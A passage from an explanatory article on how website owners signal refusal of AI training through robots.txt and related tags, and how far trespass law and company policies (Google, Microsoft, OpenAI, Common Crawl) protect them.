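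The companies that read these signals also decide how broadly to interpret them. Google plans to treat the new signal as a refusal of Google-Extended too, unless a site has separate rules for that token. It may therefore also stop using the site's pages to support answers in its Gemini apps. Microsoft, by contrast, is narrowing its interpretation of an older signal. In 2023 it began to treat a NoArchive tag, the kind of tag Blake Field left out, as a limit on AI use, but it will stop doing so after 1 March 2027.

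On land, a visitor couldn't cancel a sign like that. But the ordinary English meaning of NoArchive has nothing to do with AI, and the tag acquired its AI meaning only because Microsoft announced it. Once Microsoft withdraws the announcement, an owner who leaves the tag in place will have a weak argument that it still denies permission for anything to do with training. "Disallow: /" doesn't have this problem, because its meaning comes from a published standard and from its own words.

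Other proposals would let owners charge for crawling. Really Simple Licensing, which began in 2025, lets owners use robots.txt to point crawlers to licence terms that can include payment. *terms.txt* describes robots.txt as a preference signal "being asked to do the work of a licensing system". In trespass law, a clear demand for payment is also, for anyone who won't pay, a refusal like eBay's letter to Bidder's Edge. Licence terms would make an owner's notice more precise, but the owner would still have to show that the crawler's operator knew or had reason to know of them.

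### Companies that never visited

Common Crawl is a non-profit that crawls the web with a program called CCBot and publishes what it collects. The news site's file doesn't name CCBot, so CCBot may copy everything outside /archive/. An AI company can then download the articles from Common Crawl and train on them without sending any requests to the news site.

Trespass law gives the owner almost no help here, because CCBot had permission and the AI company never entered the site. Even if CCBot had crawled the site against the file's instructions, the trespasser would have been Common Crawl. Someone who buys stolen apples may have to return them, but has not trespassed in the orchard. The owner would have a better claim if the AI company had commissioned the crawl, because a person who sends someone else onto land can be liable for the trespass.

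Many owners refuse CCBot by name. It was among the crawlers that start-ups blocked most often in the October 2026 sample, on 13 sites compared with 11 for GPTBot. In Zyte's larger sample, more sites disallowed GPTBot (8.4%) than CCBot (7.3%), so at least one site in a hundred refused OpenAI's crawler but left this other route open. Refusing CCBot also does not affect copies it has already made.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, called the new training signal "window dressing", partly because the four companies have not promised to stop using Common Crawl or buying from other scrapers. They may have promised more than he suggests, at least to owners who use the older rules. OpenAI treats a ban on GPTBot as a refusal of training, and doesn't limit this to pages that GPTBot fetched. If OpenAI trained on the news site's articles from someone else's archive,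 the owner could say that OpenAI had broken its own published policy. Like Reddit's claim against Anthropic, this would be a claim about a misleading promise, and the owner would not need to prove trespass.
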